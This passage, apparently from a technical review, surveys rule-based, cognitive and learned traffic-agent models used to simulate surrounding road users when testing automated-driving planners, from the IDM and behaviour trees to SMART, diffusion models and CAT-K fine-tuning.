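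Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022) object in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* that such languages specify what a vehicle must do but not how it moves. Each simulator generates the movement in its own way, so the same script can produce different manoeuvres in different simulators. Some simulators simply assign the new position or speed, even if no real car could reach it in time.

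Engineers can avoid this by giving the car a complete path to follow once the trigger fires, but from then on it reacts no more than a replayed car. If the planner brakes just after the trigger, the scripted car still cuts in at the scripted point, perhaps 30 m ahead, and the test doesn't create the intended situation. Queiroz and colleagues tried to express 18 types of pre-crash situation from a US government catalogue with fixed paths, and succeeded with only four. Lane changes and crossing paths were the hardest to express.

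The researchers' own model directs the scripted car with a behaviour tree, a technique from video games. A tree contains simple tasks joined by operators. A "sequence" operator runs its tasks in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" operator tries them in order until one succeeds. In the cut-in, a sequence could make the car adjust its speed until it is 12 m ahead and then change lane. If the planner speeds up, the scripted car speeds up too. The researchers could express all 18 types with such trees, except one variant.

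A script suits a narrow question, such as whether the planner can handle a cut-in at 12 m. It can't show how often the planner would encounter such a cut-in, because the engineer wrote the cut-in into the test.

### Where the numbers come from

The IDM's parameters have plain meanings, so engineers can describe different drivers by choosing different values. Kesting and colleagues propose settings for three kinds of car driver in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. The last row of the table applies them to the cut-in at 12 m, with a desired speed of 20 m/s for every driver and no cap on braking.

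| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap T | 1.8 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Gap at standstill s0 | 4 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Maximum acceleration a_max | 1.0 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking b | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Initial braking in the cut-in | 19.2 m/s² | 13.0 m/s² | 7.4 m/s² |

Even the aggressive driver nearly makes an emergency stop. With braking capped at 8 m/s², the timid and normal drivers start braking identically, so much of the variety among drivers disappears just when the vehicle under test does something unusual.

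Engineers draw each driver's parameters at random so that traffic doesn't consist of three groups of identical drivers. Kesting and colleagues suggest varying the parameters by 20% around their typical values. Liang drew the standstill gap from a bell curve centred on 2.5 m and comfortable braking from one centred on 2.5 m/s², and also gave every driver a random degree of imperfection. Liang matched each car's preferred speed to its behaviour in the recording, but set most other distributions by hand.

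Calibration replaces such choices with values fitted to data. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, fitted the desired speeds in Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator. They filmed 178 cars and 33 lorries on a German motorway for about two minutes from a light aircraft. They assumed that desired speeds follow a bell curve for each type of vehicle, which left four unknowns, an average and a spread for each type.

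The fit works by trial and improvement. The researchers pick values for the unknowns, run the simulation and estimate the distribution φ of the simulated speeds. They then look up how probable each recorded speed is under that distribution, and add up the logarithms:

−ln L = −Σ ln φ_car(v_k) − Σ ln φ_lorry(v_l)

A lower total means the recording is more likely under the simulation, so a search program adjusts the four values until the total stops falling. The best fit was an average of 131 km/h with a spread of 17 km/h for cars, and an average of 89 km/h with a spread of 6 km/h for lorries. Most of 100 searches from different starting values ended at the same values. Some made the spread for cars too wide because a few drivers had driven faster than 160 km/h.

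This fit makes the simulated speeds realistic, but it contains no information about what drivers do when somebody cuts in. Eisemann and colleagues also varied the ten parameters of Vissim's following model one at a time. Only the preferred time gap and how early a driver slows down for a slower car clearly affected how close cars came to colliding. The researchers plan to fit these two parameters as well. But most recorded driving is uneventful, so parameters that fit it well may still be wrong for a gap that few recorded drivers faced.

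### The rule-following cars in nuPlan

In the nuPlan benchmark, engineers can replace replayed cars with cars that follow the IDM. Each car starts with its recorded position and speed. Karnchanachari and colleagues explain that it then follows the centre line of its lane on the map, and the IDM controls only its speed. It never changes lane, swerves or moves aside to let somebody through.

Such a car responds only to what is ahead of it in its own path. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a version of the benchmark with learned traffic, shows the effects at a junction. A rule-driven car coming from the right took priority every time because its rule did not make it react to the vehicle under test. Another kept to its centre line through a turn and drove into the path of the vehicle under test, whereas the learned car moved over.

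Suppose the vehicle under test edges out of a side road in front of an IDM car travelling at 15 m/s. If the IDM car responds only when the vehicle blocks its lane 12 m ahead, it would need to brake at 9.4 m/s² to stop in time. Its braking is capped at 8 m/s², so it hits the vehicle. A human driver might have seen the bonnet appear three seconds earlier, from 57 m away, and after one second of reaction time could have stopped by braking at 2.7 m/s².

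Peng, Yao and colleagues ran the same planner among different kinds of traffic. Its collision rate was 2.33% with IDM cars, 1.53% with replayed cars and 1.45% with their learned cars. The planner had learned to imitate human drivers, so it probably stayed close to the recorded path, where replay causes few false alarms. The IDM cars could brake, unlike the replayed cars, but they had left their own recorded paths and no longer gave way where the real drivers had. They were too cautious towards cars ahead, though, keeping longer times to collision than real traffic.

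A car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives way at once to anyone who pushes in front of it, but it does not give way to traffic approaching from the side. Montali and colleagues' description of rule-following cars as "overly accommodating" therefore fits only the first behaviour. That behaviour produces false passes when the automated vehicle cuts in recklessly, while the failure to give way to side traffic produces false alarms at junctions. A simulator with priority rules, such as SUMO, should produce fewer of these false alarms, so a result from "IDM traffic" is hard to interpret without knowing which other rules the simulator includes.

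### What rules can and cannot do

Despite these faults, engineers have good reasons to keep using rules. SUMO needs fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while the learned models Liang compared it with have up to about ten million. When a simulated car brakes oddly, an engineer can put the numbers into the equation and find the term responsible, as with the 13.6 m/s² above. The IDM has no random element, so the same situation always produces the same reaction. A developer who reruns a failed test after a repair therefore knows that the traffic's rules have not changed. Rules also work on a new street without new recordings, if a map is available.

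Control over the traffic matters most when a test targets a particular situation. Queiroz and colleagues argue that even the most realistic traffic is unsuitable if the tester can't make it reach that situation. Lowering the IDM's time gap T from 1.5 to 1.0 seconds makes every driver follow more closely, and the engineer knows exactly what changed. This may be why *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark with several kinds of learned traffic, also includes the IDM.

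Rule-based models also perform well in long runs. In 60-second runs, Liang measured an off-road rate of 0.7% for SUMO's vehicles and 2.1% for those of SMART, a leading learned model. The two had similar collision rates. SUMO's off-road rate is lower partly because its vehicles can only move along lanes, so they have little opportunity to leave the road.

The same design excludes much of what people do. Liang's examples include drivers inching forward to show that they intend to go, making three-point turns or swerving round an obstacle. Pedestrians in SUMO stay on pavements and crossings, and its cyclists do not ride against the traffic or switch between road and pavement. Engineers could add a rule for each of these behaviours, as Liang did for parked cars, but each new rule needs its own parameters and can conflict with existing rules.

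Adding manoeuvres would still leave out human error. Kesting and colleagues point out in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* that the traditional models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. Crashes in such simulations come from numerical instability or from situations in which no braking could help, and the researchers say that these crashes cannot explain or predict real ones. The IDM equation does not represent a driver who looks down at a phone for two seconds. To include such a driver, a modeller has to describe what the driver sees, when they notice it and how long they take to respond.

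## Models built from theories of human perception and decision

Cognitive scientists have theories of how people perceive and decide, and some traffic researchers build driver models from them. These models are still hand-specified, but their equations describe the driver's perception and decisions, which determine how the car moves. The researchers then fit a few parameters, such as the driver's caution, to measurements of people.

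### Evidence accumulation

The simplest way to give a simulated driver a reaction time is a fixed delay, like the one second in the cut-in scene. Real delays depend on the situation. Evidence accumulation models reproduce this by treating a decision as a running total of evidence that triggers an action when it reaches a boundary. Psychologists developed them to explain choices in laboratory tasks. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications that apply them to traffic, nearly all with some version of the drift-diffusion equation:

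dD = v dt + σ dW

Here D is the total evidence so far, the drift v is the rate at which evidence comes in, and σ dW is random noise. Braking models usually have one boundary and predict only when the driver acts. Choice models have two boundaries, such as one for going and one for waiting, and predict both the choice and its timing. Half of the publications add a "non-decision time" for seeing the situation and moving the foot.

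In models of braking, the drift usually depends on looming, the rate at which the car ahead grows in the driver's field of view. Suppose the car that cuts in is 1.8 m wide and the following driver's eyes are 2 m behind their own front bumper. At a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 3 m/s, the image widens by 1.6 degrees a second. At a gap of 3 m and the same closing speed, it widens by 12 degrees a second, so the evidence reaches the boundary sooner and the driver reacts faster. This could change the result of the reckless cut-in. A driver who takes one second to react hits the car, but one who takes 0.7 seconds still has 0.9 m left and can avoid contact by braking at 5 m/s².

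The same idea works for gap acceptance, the decision whether a gap in traffic is long enough to use. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, studied it with 16 people in a driving simulator. Whenever a participant stopped at a junction to turn left, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving. The researchers analysed 1,878 turns, and in 47% of them the participant went first. They modelled the decision as

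dx = α (TTA + βd − θ) dt + dW, with boundaries at ±b₀ / (1 + exp(−k(TTA − τ)))

TTA is the oncoming car's time to arrival, d is its distance, and β is the weight given to distance. Evidence builds up for going when TTA + βd is above the critical value θ, and for waiting when it is below. The parameter α sets how strongly the evidence counts. The decision boundaries move closer together as the car approaches, so a driver who is short of time decides on less evidence. The parameter k sets how sharply the boundaries move together, and τ sets the time to arrival at which they do.

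With the illustrative values α = 3, β = 0.01 s/m, θ = 6.2 s, b₀ = 1.5, k = 1 per second and τ = 5 s, and the oncoming car 120 m away, the drift starts at 3 × (6 + 1.2 − 6.2) = +3 per second if the car is 6 seconds from arriving. If it is 4 seconds away, the drift starts at −3 per second, which is equally strong evidence for waiting. But the boundaries start at ±1.10 at 6 seconds and only ±0.40 at 4 seconds. Without noise, the driver decides to go after 0.43 seconds in the first case and to wait after 0.12 seconds in the second. Noise has more influence when the boundaries are close, and at 4 seconds it makes roughly one driver in twelve turn anyway, with far less time to complete the turn.

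Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted eight parameters to each driver separately, the six above plus the average and spread of the non-decision time. Drivers went more often when the oncoming car was farther away in time or distance. When they went, they started sooner if the car was closer in time, but its distance had no clear effect. The model reproduced both patterns, although it described one participant's choices poorly. It also predicted behaviour in conditions that the researchers had left out of the fit.

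The wider evidence mostly favours accumulation as an account of timing. Seven of the publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed compared it with a fixed threshold, where the driver acts as soon as looming or another cue is strong enough. The results favoured accumulation in five, showed a partial improvement in one and favoured the threshold in one. In one of the five, an ordinary statistical regression predicted brake timing better than either model. Researchers also disagree about whether the boundaries need to shrink. The field is small, and 23 of the 28 publications reviewed share an author with the review.

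### Two drivers resolving a merge

The oncoming car in the left-turn experiment never changes speed, so only one person makes a decision. In a merge, each driver's movement affects what the other does. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) therefore model both drivers together in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*.

Their data come from a coupled simulator, where two people drive in the same virtual scene. Eighteen volunteers formed nine fixed pairs, and each person watched a screen that showed two roads from above, joining at a single point. Because of a curtain and noise-cancelling headphones, they could communicate only through the movement of their cars. The cars first went through a 50 m tunnel at about 10 m/s, where the drivers could watch but not act. Over the next 50 m they could accelerate and brake but not steer. Neither driver had right of way, and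 both were told to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision. The researchers varied the speed difference (up to 0.8 m/s) and how far ahead one car would be at the merge point (up to 4 m). In all 11 combinations the cars would collide if nobody acted. Each pair drove every combination ten times, for a total of 990 trials.

In the model, each simulated driver has a plan for their own speed and a belief about where the other car will be. The belief is a spread of probable positions based on the other car's position, speed and acceleration. It widens if that car behaves inconsistently. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap. When it rises above the driver's upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan. When it has stayed below a lower threshold for a while, the driver returns to normal driving. Otherwise, the driver keeps the current plan. In his doctoral thesis,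 *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) argues that people have neither the time nor the mental capacity to optimise constantly, so they look for a plan that is good enough.

The researchers fitted the two thresholds separately for each of the 18 drivers. They also fitted one set of functions, which gives the driver who is behind more reason to act, to all the drivers' data together. They chose another ten parameters by hand.

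The simulated drivers held one acceleration for a while and then switched to another, as the human drivers did. In some human pairs, one person made nearly all the adjustments needed to avoid a collision, and the model reproduced this by giving the two drivers different risk thresholds. It also reproduced how a lead at the merge point affects who goes first. The average gap between the cars was 4.8 m in the model and 4.5 m among people. The model matched the gaps of individual pairs less closely, and its simulated drivers occasionally stopped completely, which no human did.

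Siebinga and colleagues consider it likely that their model's mechanisms correspond to those in people, because the model matches behaviour at several levels at once. But they compared it with the same trials they had used to fit it, which does not show how well it would predict new drivers or a different road. They also left out the trials that ended in a collision (28 among people and 29 in the model) as infrequent edge cases, although these are among the most interesting trials for a safety test.

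### Optimal behaviour with imperfect eyesight

Computational rationality assumes that people choose the best available action within the limits of what they can perceive and how they can move. Wang's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applies this assumption to people crossing a road.

If crossing takes three seconds, a pedestrian with perfect judgement could use any longer gap in traffic. But if the pedestrian's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of half a second, a gap that looks 3.5 seconds long has about a 1 in 6 chance of being too short. For a gap that looks 4.5 seconds long, the chance is about 1 in 700. It is therefore sensible for somebody who can't measure gaps exactly to refuse a 3.5-second gap, even if this looks overcautious to an observer with a stopwatch.

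Wang finds the best behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties and gradually learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The simulated pedestrian has only a noisy view of the approaching vehicle and learns its policy without copying people's crossings. Wang uses human data to fit the parameters outside the policy, such as the amount of visual noise, so that the resulting behaviour resembles people's.

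The first study compares the model with people who watched virtual traffic through a headset. Wang tested four versions: with visual noise, with a dislike of looming vehicles, with both and with neither. Adding only the dislike of looming did not change the share of accepted gaps. The model with noisy vision reproduced how crossing decisions depend on the vehicle's time to arrival and speed. A second study adds the mechanics of walking, and its model reproduces the trade-off people make between saving time and saving effort. In a third, the pedestrian and the driver both learn, and their encounters show yielding and gradual speed changes like those in recordings of real traffic.

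Wang also tested a full automated-driving system among simulated pedestrians. Human-like pedestrians from COMMOTIONS, an earlier Leeds model that includes evidence accumulation, accepted gaps more realistically than the rule-based pedestrians in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. This result supports psychological models in general but does not test computational rationality.

A driver model that optimises a reward does not necessarily behave like a human. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) examined a model that chooses actions to maximise a reward learned from recorded driving. On data from German motorways, only 40% of the model's predictions showed the correct manoeuvre.

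### Recent uses: ReD and BERTHA

Waymo (2026) uses a model of this family, ReD (Reference Driver), as its benchmark of a careful, competent human when it assesses how well its automated vehicles avoid crashes. ReD does not control the surrounding traffic. Its predecessor, NIEON, models when an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict would respond. ReD also models whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both, and how they correct the manoeuvre as the situation develops. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses NIEON to assess Waymo's system in reconstructed fatal collisions.

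*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents the research behind ReD. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise. The simulated driver predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic rules, and checks whether the current plan still leads to a good outcome. Surprise accumulates faster the worse the plan looks, and when it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. In one run, the simulated driver was travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind a car that braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move the foot to the brake, so braking began after 1.4 seconds.

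The researchers adjusted the parameters by hand to fit two situations. One was a braking car ahead, for which they used published summaries of many people's responses. The other was an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, with 21 or 22 human responses for each of three angles. They then ran the model, unchanged, in a third situation, where a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way, and compared its responses with the first responses of 26 people in each of two variants. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the people's. Like the people, the simulated driver avoided most crashes in the easier variant and often crashed in the harder one.

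When the oncoming car approached at the middle angle, most people crashed, and the model did so in 82.3% of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans cut this to 51.6%. When the researchers removed evidence accumulation, the simulated driver reacted so early that it avoided every collision in the harder junction variant. A benchmark of human driving has to include such failures, or it would hold the automated vehicle to a standard that people cannot meet. Even if the model matches people in a simulator study, it may not drive like a *careful and competent* person, and deciding whether it does requires a judgement about the standard as well as the data.

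The European research project BERTHA has a broader aim than ReD, which is already used for a specific purpose in one company's safety assessment. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026), the project has developed driver models that represent the diversity of human driving and placed them in an open-source repository. Developers can build them into their own tests and virtual validation. The announcement reports no results from tests that used the BERTHA models.

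### Do causes carry over to conflicts?

Supporters of these models argue that they should extrapolate better to conflicts than models learned from recordings. Recorded traffic contains few near-crashes, so a learned model has few examples to imitate. Drivers have the same perceptual and physical limits in an emergency as in ordinary driving, so a model that includes the causes of a late reaction can predict that reaction in a conflict that nobody recorded.

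The junction test in the ReD research supports this argument because the parameters it used came from other situations. Schumann and colleagues also tried a learned model, ADAPT, on the oncoming-car scenario and found it did not capture human behaviour well. This result covers only one learned model in one scenario, and they suspect the model's training data contained too few critical situations.

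Accumulation models did less well in other tests. Bontje and colleagues describe an early one that reproduced braking behind slowing cars but braked too early behind stationary ones. Another group applied an accumulation model of pedestrians to new data without refitting it, and it matched the data in fewer conditions than a simpler model with a perceptual threshold. So a model that encodes causes can extrapolate well, but only if those causes are correct and include all that matter in the new situation. Only ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on withheld observations, a new condition or an independent dataset.

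### Are the parameters interpretable?

Each parameter in these models has a psychological meaning, which should make them easier to understand than a neural network. Cornelisse asks whether this still holds when a model has 20 interacting parameters, since people can keep only a limited number of variables in mind. The largest accumulation models in the review by Bontje and colleagues have about 20 parameters, all fitted at once.

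Even two parameters can be hard to estimate separately. In a model with one boundary and a constant drift, the average decision time is the boundary divided by the drift. If both double, the average stays the same and only the spread shrinks. With few or noisy observations, a researcher might not be able to tell a cautious driver who takes in evidence quickly from a less cautious one who takes it in slowly. Most of the publications that estimated parameters pooled all participants into one fit, so the fitted parameters may not describe any individual.

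This weakens claims about what the parameters reveal about drivers, but an engineer often only needs to explain the simulated driver's behavior. If it brakes too late, the engineer can see whether the delay came from noticing the danger, accumulating evidence or moving the foot. Researchers can also remove one mechanism at a time and see what changes, as Schumann and colleagues did with seven simplified versions of their model. Cornelisse suggests defining interpretability separately for each use, and these models work well for tracing the cause of a late reaction.

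### From one conflict to a whole street

The narrow range of situations these models cover is a more serious limitation for simulated traffic. Siebinga's merge has two cars and no steering. Finding each driver's thresholds is already slow and imprecise, and the researchers expect adding steering to make it harder. The ReD research tested only encounters with one other vehicle, which its simulated driver assumes will not react. Schumann, Engström and colleagues, in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, extend the approach to two interacting road users, but a busy junction may have dozens.

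The ReD team programmed only the traffic norms that each scenario needed, such as staying in lane or giving way. Simulating a street with more road users would require many more norms, including some that depend on what others do. For each driver, the simulation would also have to generate and compare possible futures several times a second, which takes far more computation than evaluating the IDM's equation.

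More data would help, but conflicts are rare and the recordings are sensitive. Cornelisse reports from a 2025 workshop that researchers had made progress with conflicts in small, controlled settings but still struggled to extend this to rare, high-stakes situations, partly because people's responses to them vary so much. The shortage also affects models built from theory, because researchers need data on human responses to check them. Schumann and colleagues propose using a learned model to generate the possible futures that their simulated driver considers. Learned models run much faster and can pick up behaviour on complicated roads from large datasets, without anyone writing down each norm.

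## Models learned from recorded traffic

A learned model imitates recorded road users, so nobody has to write rules for how drivers yield, merge or overtake. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a traffic situation as input and outputs a movement. A training program adjusts the parameters until the outputs resemble what the recorded road users did. Engineers still choose the network's inputs and outputs and how the program measures the mismatch between the outputs and the recordings.

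### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train such a network. A program cuts recordings into examples, each pairing a situation with what a road user did next, and the network learns to predict the action from the situation.

These models typically take as input about a second of past movement for every nearby road user, together with the map and the traffic lights. Chen and colleagues compare three formats for the map. A pixel image is quick to process, but it gives the left and right edges of a lane the same label. A list of lines and points is more precise but takes more computation. A graph can also record how elements of the scene relate, but large graphs are hard to handle. The model may output a steering and acceleration command, a change of position, or a short path.

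Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, give a common form of the training objective:

L(θ) = average of −log π_θ(a | s)

Here s is a recorded situation, a is what the road user did in it, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a network with parameters θ assigns to that action. An example adds 0.51 to the total if this probability is 60%, and 2.30 if it is 10%. Lowering the average therefore makes the recorded behaviour more likely under the model.

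Some researchers instead minimise the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action, which can give very bad predictions when people act differently in the same situation. Suppose a broken-down car blocks the middle lane, and half the recorded drivers pass it on the left and half on the right. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs into the car.

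Most traffic models output several candidate movements, with a probability for each. *Multiverse Transformer* (Wang, Zhao and Yi, 2023) describes a network that predicts 64 possible paths for each road user over the next second. The simulator picks one and carries out only the first tenth of a second before the network predicts again. Predicting further ahead than the simulator uses makes the network account for where a movement leads. *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of such models, found that predicting two seconds ahead instead of half a second made every model tested more realistic, even though the simulator used only the first half-second. Predicting more than two seconds ahead improved realism little further.

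### Why small errors compound

In training, the network always starts from a recorded position that a real road user reached, but in a rollout it starts from wherever its own last movement left it. A simulated car that is 1.8 m wide and travels at 15 m/s with its heading one degree off drifts sideways by 0.26 m every second. If it started in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it crosses the marking after about three seconds. Human drivers correct such an error long before that, so the recordings contain few cars that are half out of their lane by mistake. With few examples of this situation to learn from, the network predicts less accurately and the car drifts further. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those in use distribution shift.

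Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a run of T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The human expert is π\*, and ε is the probability that the network π errs in a situation taken from the expert's own runs. For an eight-second rollout of 80 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated errors would add Tε = 80 × 0.001 = 0.08 to the total cost. Under the bound, the added cost can be as high as T²ε = 80² × 0.001 = 6.4.

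The bound grows with the square of the rollout's length because an error at the first step can spoil all 80 steps, an error at the second can spoil 79, and so on. The total is 0.001 × (80 + 79 + … + 1), or about 3.2, which is 40 times what it would be if each error spoiled only its own step. Doubling the length of the rollout quadruples the bound.

Quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross and Bagnell found problems in which it occurs, but a simulated car that drifts and recovers within a second spoils ten steps rather than eighty. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, with the logarithmic objective above, the number of recordings needed to imitate a deterministic expert does not depend on the length of the run. Drivers are not deterministic, so this guarantee does not cover them. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can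 grow exponentially with the length of the run when the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, but at most polynomially when the network chooses from a fixed list. It also shows that cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough, but ordinary driving, with its constant small corrections, may not provide such data.

### SMART: traffic as a language

The leading models of recent years choose each movement from a fixed list. They work like language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats half a second of movement as a token.

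SMART builds its vocabulary of motion tokens by cutting recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and using a clustering algorithm to select a representative set. The version with 7 million parameters has 1,024 tokens for each type of road user (vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians). For a car at 15 m/s, one token might mean "7.5 m straight ahead" and another "7.4 m ahead, turning two degrees left". Eight seconds of driving become a sequence of 16 tokens.

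Recorded movements rarely match a token exactly, so the program chooses each token from the position where the previous one left the car, not from the recorded position. If rounding has left the car 5 cm too far back, the next token can correct the error. This also exposes the network to slightly displaced positions like those that occur in simulation. Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of token model with and without such positions and tested it on 150 scenes. The model's realism score on the Waymo benchmark was 0.667 without them and 0.759 with them. Much of the success of token models may thus come from a step that researchers introduced to reduce rounding errors.

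The map also becomes tokens, each a piece of road no more than 5 m long. The network predicts a car's next movement from the car's earlier movements, the road nearby and other road users within 50 m. It uses attention, a calculation that gives more weight to the more relevant parts of this input. The 50 m radius is short on a motorway, where a car at 130 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. A queue farther ahead can affect the car's predicted movement only through the vehicles in between.

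The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one that matches the recording. In simulation, the program takes the five most likely tokens for each road user, draws one according to their probabilities, moves all the road users and repeats. Five options at each of 16 steps allow about 150 billion sequences per road user, so two rollouts of one scene soon differ. The program draws tokens for all road users at the same moment, so two cars at a merge may both get one that takes them forward. Half a second later, the network takes both movements into account, and one car can give way.

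Always taking the most likely token would make the rollouts nearly identical, while drawing from the whole vocabulary would allow odd movements. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, got better realism scores from SMART by drawing from the 40 or 48 most likely tokens instead of five. The score understates how much the cutoff matters for a safety test, because the cutoff can remove a rare event even if the network has learned the right probability for it. If one driver in a hundred fails to brake for a cut-in, and the token for holding speed is not among the five most likely, the simulated driver always brakes, however many rollouts an engineer runs.

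A SMART model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7591 on the 2024 version of the realism score. The organisers revise the calculation every year, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within the same year's version. A SMART model of the same size scored 0.6587 on the 2023 version and 0.7814 on the 2025 version.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a plausible result remains. In traffic simulation, the result is a trajectory for every road user. For 30 road users with 80 positions each and two coordinates per position, the model generates all 4,800 numbers together.

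In training, a program takes a recorded set of trajectories x₀ and mixes it with noise:

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level k rises, so the trajectories go from slightly jittery to unrecognisable. The network receives x_k, the noise level, the map and the past second of traffic, and learns to predict ε. To generate new traffic, the simulator starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats the subtraction at each lower level.

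With the broken-down car in the middle lane, the network's first estimate may well be a useless average of passing left and passing right. But the random starting noise slightly favours one side, and each later step strengthens that choice, so the final path passes the car properly, and different starting noise gives different futures.

Because the network denoises all the trajectories together, it can make them consistent with one another. In the recordings, one of two drivers at a merge usually yields, so the network learns to turn the noise into a future in which one yields. A token model has to resolve, during the rollout, any conflict over who goes first.

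Generating eight seconds at once causes a problem in testing when the planner departs from the path generated for the vehicle under test. The other road users keep following trajectories that fit that path, so they are no more reactive than in log replay. The simulator therefore has to run only the beginning of the trajectories, update the scene with what the planner did and generate the rest again, much as the Multiverse Transformer does with its one-second paths.

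This repetition takes a lot of computation. If removing the noise takes 50 passes through the network, regenerating every half-second requires 800 passes for an eight-second rollout, compared with 16 for SMART. Fresh noise can also make a simulated driver who had begun to yield suddenly go. Developers can reduce both problems by keeping the unused part of the previous trajectories, adding a little noise and removing it in a few passes. If they add too little, though, the road users follow their old trajectories too closely and react late to the planner.

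Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), who work on token models, describe diffusion models in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* as good at producing varied futures but slow, weak at interactions and less reliable in long runs. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, a diffusion model called VBD scored 0.7200 on the 2024 version of the realism score, 0.039 below SMART. The two models differ in more than their method of generation, so this result does not show which method is better. nuPlan-R uses a diffusion model for its learned cars.

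### Training inside the rollout

To reduce compounding errors, a network needs training in the situations that its own errors create. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, in which the trained network drives, an expert says what to do in each situation it reaches, and training continues with these examples added. Under suitable conditions, the gap between the network's performance and the expert's then grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square. DAgger worked in two video games, but traffic researchers can't ask thousands of recorded drivers what they would have done in the situations a network reaches.

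Bitzer and colleagues use the recording in place of the expert. In their program, the network drives every car for ten seconds, and the program adds up the squared distances between the resulting positions and the recorded ones. Because the equations of motion are differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in an action at one second would have altered the car's position at eight seconds, and adjust the network to reduce this sum.

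The tests used 16 hours of drone recordings from German motorway entries and exits, with an average of 26 simulated cars per scene. After behaviour cloning, 3.1% of the cars collided within ten seconds. Training inside the rollout cut this to 0.51%, compared with 0.8% for cars that followed the IDM and changed lanes by the MOBIL rule. The model trained this way also matched the recorded speeds and accelerations far better than the rules did. Its collision rate still amounts to roughly one crash in every 15 ten-second scenes, far more than on a real motorway.

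The method is weak where drivers have a real choice. If the recorded driver stayed in lane and the simulated one overtakes, the program treats this as an error, although many people would have done the same. Bitzer and colleagues suspect that motorway driving offers too few alternatives for this to matter much. It would matter more at a junction where a car can turn left, turn right or go straight on.

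Adding a direct penalty for collisions reduced them further, to 0.39%, but made the traffic less realistic in other ways. The mismatch in accelerations more than doubled, and the share of time cars spent off the road rose from 0.7% to 2.5%. Training the driving network against a second network, which learned to distinguish simulated states from recorded ones, also reduced collisions to 0.39% but without these side effects.

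### CAT-K

Zhang and colleagues address the problem of alternative choices with a method called CAT-K ("closest among top K"). They first train SMART by cloning and then fine-tune it on its own rollouts. At every step, the program executes, for each road user, whichever of the K most likely tokens ends closest to the recorded position. The network then learns to predict the token, out of the whole vocabulary, that would bring the road user from its new position closest to the recording.

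Suppose the recorded driver turned left at a junction, but the network assigns a higher probability to going straight on. If the program drew tokens at random, the simulated car might go straight on, and the training target would then be to cut across the junction towards the recorded path. With CAT-K, the car turns left as long as the network assigns some probability to turning left. The turn is slightly inaccurate, and the network learns to correct the error.

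With K at 1, the car always follows the network's most likely token. With K as large as the vocabulary, it follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow, which amounts to ordinary cloning. On a sample of 880 scenes, fine-tuning with K at 32 raised the realism score from 0.758 to 0.762, while fine-tuning on random draws from the five most likely tokens lowered it to 0.648. Training on the network's own errors therefore helps only if the recording still provides a sensible target for correcting them.

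### Reinforcement fine-tuning: SMART-R1

Cloning and CAT-K both reward a network for predicting the right token, but engineers also care about outcomes such as collisions and red-light violations. These either happen or don't, so a program can't calculate how to reduce them by a small adjustment of each movement. Pei and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, which needs only a score for the finished rollout. Their model, SMART-R1, takes the realism score itself as the reward r:

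A = r − 0.77

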